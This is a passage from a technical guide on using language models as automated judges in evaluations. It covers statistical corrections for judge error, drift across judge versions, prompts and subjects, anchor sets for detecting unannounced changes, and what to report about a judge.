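The correction still works under one kind of shift, a change in the share of bad outputs. Testers can measure the judge on a set where half the outputs are bad and correct the rate for a stream where 10% are bad, provided the judge is equally likely to catch a bad output in both. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the graded model's accuracy at 50% and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Their estimate stayed unbiased, while the other corrections they tried were biased whenever that share differed from 50%.

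One of those others adds the judge's average error to the reported rate. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. With a fail counted as 1 and a pass as 0:

corrected failure rate = reported failure rate + average of (true verdict − judge's verdict) over the labelled outputs

In a random sample of the stream above, the judge fails 18% of outputs when 10% are truly bad, so the average error is −0.08 and the corrected rate is 10%. In a set where half the outputs are bad, the judge fails 50%, so the average error is zero and the formula leaves the stream's incorrect 18% unchanged.

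The advantage of this method is precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has a smaller variance than the correction by sensitivity and specificity when the labelled and graded outputs come from the same population. They also examine a version that gives the judge less weight:

corrected failure rate = true failure rate in the labelled sample + *w* × (judge's failure rate on the graded outputs − judge's failure rate on the labelled sample)

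A weight *w* of 1 gives the simple version. Their variance formulas give these margins when the judge grades 10,000 outputs and people label a separate random sample of 200 from the same stream:

| Method | 95% margin around 10% |
|---|---:|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±5.3 points |
| Correction by average error | ±4.3 points |
| Correction by average error, with the best weight (0.48) | ±3.3 points |

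In this example, the human labels alone give a narrower interval than correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so a team that used that correction would gain nothing from the judge's 10,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, their correction beats using the same number of human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

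The weighted version is therefore the better choice when testers can label a random sample of the outputs they are grading. The correction by sensitivity and specificity is useful when the labelled set has a different mix of good and bad outputs from the outputs being graded, as long as there is good reason to believe the judge's error rates are the same on both.

### Which changes void a pass

A pass applies to one judge grading one kind of material. A new model version, prompt or setting creates a different judge. The same judge's error rates can also change when it grades new models or a new subject. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the resulting loss of agreement with people "judge drift" and notes that it can happen even when the judge stays the same.

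#### New models to grade

Using a judge's error rates on one model's outputs to correct its results on another's can rank the two models wrongly. Suppose model A truly fails 20% of the time and model B 25%. On A's outputs the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, so it marks 34% of them as failures. On B's outputs the two rates are 70% and 90%, and it marks 25% as failures. Correcting both figures with B's error rates gives 40% for A and 25% for B. A is actually 5 points better, but it appears 9 points worse in the raw figures and 15 points worse after the correction.

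*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* documents a real case. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was truly more accurate by 4.8 points, but most of the estimates put it behind:

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
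| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted average error, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The 95% intervals for the second row lay entirely below zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. The intervals for the third row were about 100 points wide or more. Only the last method got the direction right, but it overstated the lead.

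The paper recommends measuring Youden's J separately for each graded model. A J near zero makes any correction unstable, and a large difference between models means the same error rates can't be used for all of them. Mistral Large showed both warning signs here, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

Each model in a comparison needs its own labelled outputs, even when there is no clear difference in J between the models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J could have been due to chance, but using shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

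Whether a judge passes can also depend on the source of the outputs it grades. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tested whether a judge could replace a human reviewer, with a pass mark of 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on solutions written by people and 0.00 on solutions written by models. The study had few reviewers, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a team that tested this judge only on human-written solutions would have accepted it for grading model-written ones, where it failed.

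Judges trained on answers from older models may be less accurate on answers from newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used answers from weaker models to train three models as judges, with three methods each. All nine judges did worse on answers from stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 points. These judges were fairly small and fine-tuned for the task, and a large model that works from a prompt may lose less accuracy.

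#### New subjects

Singh and colleagues' judges also lost some accuracy on questions outside their training data. The harshness of Sunkavalli's essay judges differed by as much as 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English collections. The collections differed in language, rubric and type of essay, so the cause is unclear.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied the other kind of calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right. They fitted a correction to the confidence scores in one domain, such as mathematics, and applied it in another, such as summarisation. They made 1,176 such transfers with 13 judges and eight domains.

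The difference in accuracy between two domains poorly predicted whether the correction would transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Corrections taken from another domain did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for corrections fitted to 16 labels from the new domain. The two corrections had different mathematical forms, which may explain part of the gap.

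Most of the judges were small, and the study concerns confidence scores, so its figures don't apply directly to sensitivity and specificity. But a few labels from the new subject are probably still more useful than a guess based on how different it looks.

#### A new version of the judge

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. Every change of version shifted the average score by more than chance could explain:

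| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' scores would have dropped by 133 points with no change in their writing. One Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it harsher, so the direction of the change isn't predictable. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosted service, so changes in how Amazon ran the models may have contributed.

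A judge can also become unavailable. Between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, the provider classified Claude Sonnet 4 as "legacy" and blocked Sunkavalli's access. Requests to score the 12 essays that Sunkavalli used to check for changes were all refused. The judge's Portuguese scores were complete, but it has no usable English scores, and the plan didn't allow a substitute judge.

Adjusting the new scores can restore the average. Sunkavalli found that 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct the false 133-point decline, usually leaving an error of no more than 13 points. Individual verdicts are harder to correct. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After a similar adjustment, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter.

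*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* confirms that the model alone can cause such changes. The study scored research proposals with downloaded models, whose weights nobody could alter while it ran. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 wrote a specific explanation for each of 300 proposals but gave 93% of them the same score, while its predecessor's scores varied more. An average would hide this failure, and adjusting the scores cannot repair it because they no longer distinguish good proposals from bad.

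The paper recommends a check of about 200 calls before switching, with a different response to each result:

- If more than half of the scores are identical, don't use the new judge.
- If it ranks the outputs differently, by more than repeated runs of one version do, regrade everything or keep the old judge.
- If only the average has moved, adjust the scores.

#### A new prompt or new settings

Changing the prompt can have as large an effect as changing the model. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), when the same model was told to be stricter and scored summaries again, its average scores fell by 10 to 23 points out of 100, depending on which quality it was rating. Even when Sunkavalli reworded the English rubric without meaning to change its content, the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient changed considerably, though in Portuguese it stayed nearly the same.

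Settings matter too, as the LifeSearch comparison of judges showed.

### Detecting a change nobody announced

Testers can retest a judge after they change it themselves, but a provider may alter a hosted model without notice. The citation judge's verdicts shifted partway through a single run. An anchor set, a fixed collection of labelled cases that the judge grades again at intervals, can reveal such changes. Because the cases stay the same, any shift in verdicts beyond the judge's usual random variation must come from the judge or the system that runs it.

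Regrading the same cases is efficient because each case serves as its own comparison. Sunkavalli used the existing scores to simulate a monitor that compared two versions on the same 20 essays, averaging three calls per essay. It detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of trials. The smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

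Measuring agreement with human scores was less efficient. On 20 essays, it caught the largest shift only 77% of the time and didn't show whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient. A pass/fail verdict gives less information than a score out of 1,000, so a pass/fail judge needs more anchors, such as the 100 test citations suggested for the citation judge.

Anchors are better at detecting a change than at measuring it. In the version-shift study, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the wider pool. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the difference instead. The two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cutoff, compared with 33% of the pool.

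#### False alarms from frequent checks

Testing a judge repeatedly creates the same problem as trying many judges. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li simulated a team that ran an ordinary significance test after every new anchor result, and the team raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative accumulates evidence in a running score and limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%, no matter how often anyone checks the results. It raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams. A team that schedules only a few checks can more simply divide the acceptable risk equally among them.

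Sensitivity depends on how much anchor grading the team does. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most about seven points out of 100. With 50 anchors and one regraded after every 20 new outputs, the monitor detected the change in 7% of simulations. With 200 anchors and one regraded after every five outputs, it detected the change in 100% of simulations on one dataset and 83% on another. The fourfold increase in regrading probably matters more than the increase in the number of different anchors.

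Anchors can't reveal a change in the outputs the judge is grading. If a company's new model makes errors that the judge can't recognise, the anchor results will look the same as before. To find that problem, people have to label a random sample of recent outputs.

### A retesting routine

These results suggest a routine with two separate sets of cases, one for noticing changes and one for accepting the judge again:

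1. When the judge passes, have it grade a private anchor set and store the verdicts. Include some cases close to the boundary between pass and fail, where a change is likely to appear first. Keep the set private so that it doesn't end up in a future model's training data.
2. Use a dated model version if the provider offers one. Save every graded output, so that a replacement can grade it again if the judge is withdrawn.
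3. Run the anchors on a fixed schedule, and spread them through any long grading run. Decide in advance how many changed verdicts will stop the work.
4. At regular intervals, have people label a random sample of recent outputs. Use it to update the correction and to look for new kinds of error.
5. If the anchors show a change, stop using the new verdicts until the judge passes again. Regrade the outputs from the period since the last normal check.
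6. After any change to the model, prompt or settings, test the judge on fresh locked probes. Do the same when new models or subjects enter the stream, and base the new probes on that material.
7. Apply the threshold that was registered for the original test.

The anchors shouldn't decide whether to accept a judge again, because by then the team has seen the results on them many times.

A team should not lower the threshold because the new version is cheaper or the old one is no longer available. The threshold should change only when the use changes, for example when failures become so rare that the old minimum for specificity is too low. Testers should then register the new value before they see any results. They should also correct for repeated attempts, as they would when testing several candidates.

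People should also review the anchor labels from time to time. If the standard for a good output has changed, a judge that still matches the old labels may be wrong.

### What to report about a judge

A research paper that relies on a judge should give readers enough detail to check its results. So should a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* offers a checklist that covers the correction, its intervals and the judge's error rates. Combined with the practices from earlier sections, it gives this list:

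| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge | Dated version, full prompt, settings, voting rule and dates of use |
| Verdict | Fine labels, which of them pass, and how missing or "cannot tell" verdicts count |
| Labelled cases | Number of good and bad cases, which models produced them, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed |
| Acceptance | Threshold, when it was registered, and how many judges and prompts the testers tried |
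| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals, separately for ordinary and adversarial cases and for each graded model |
| Result | Raw and corrected rates, the method of correction, and which sources of uncertainty the interval includes |
| Changes | Results of anchor checks and retests, and anything that changed during the work |

A developer that wants to keep its probes secret can still publish the counts and a hash of the file. For the running example, it could report that the judge gave a fail verdict to 18% of 10,000 outputs. On a random sample of 200 labelled outputs from the same model, the judge caught 18 of 20 bad ones (95% interval 68% to 99%) and passed 162 of 180 good ones (85% to 94%). The corrected failure rate, using the weighted average error, is 10% (7% to 13%).
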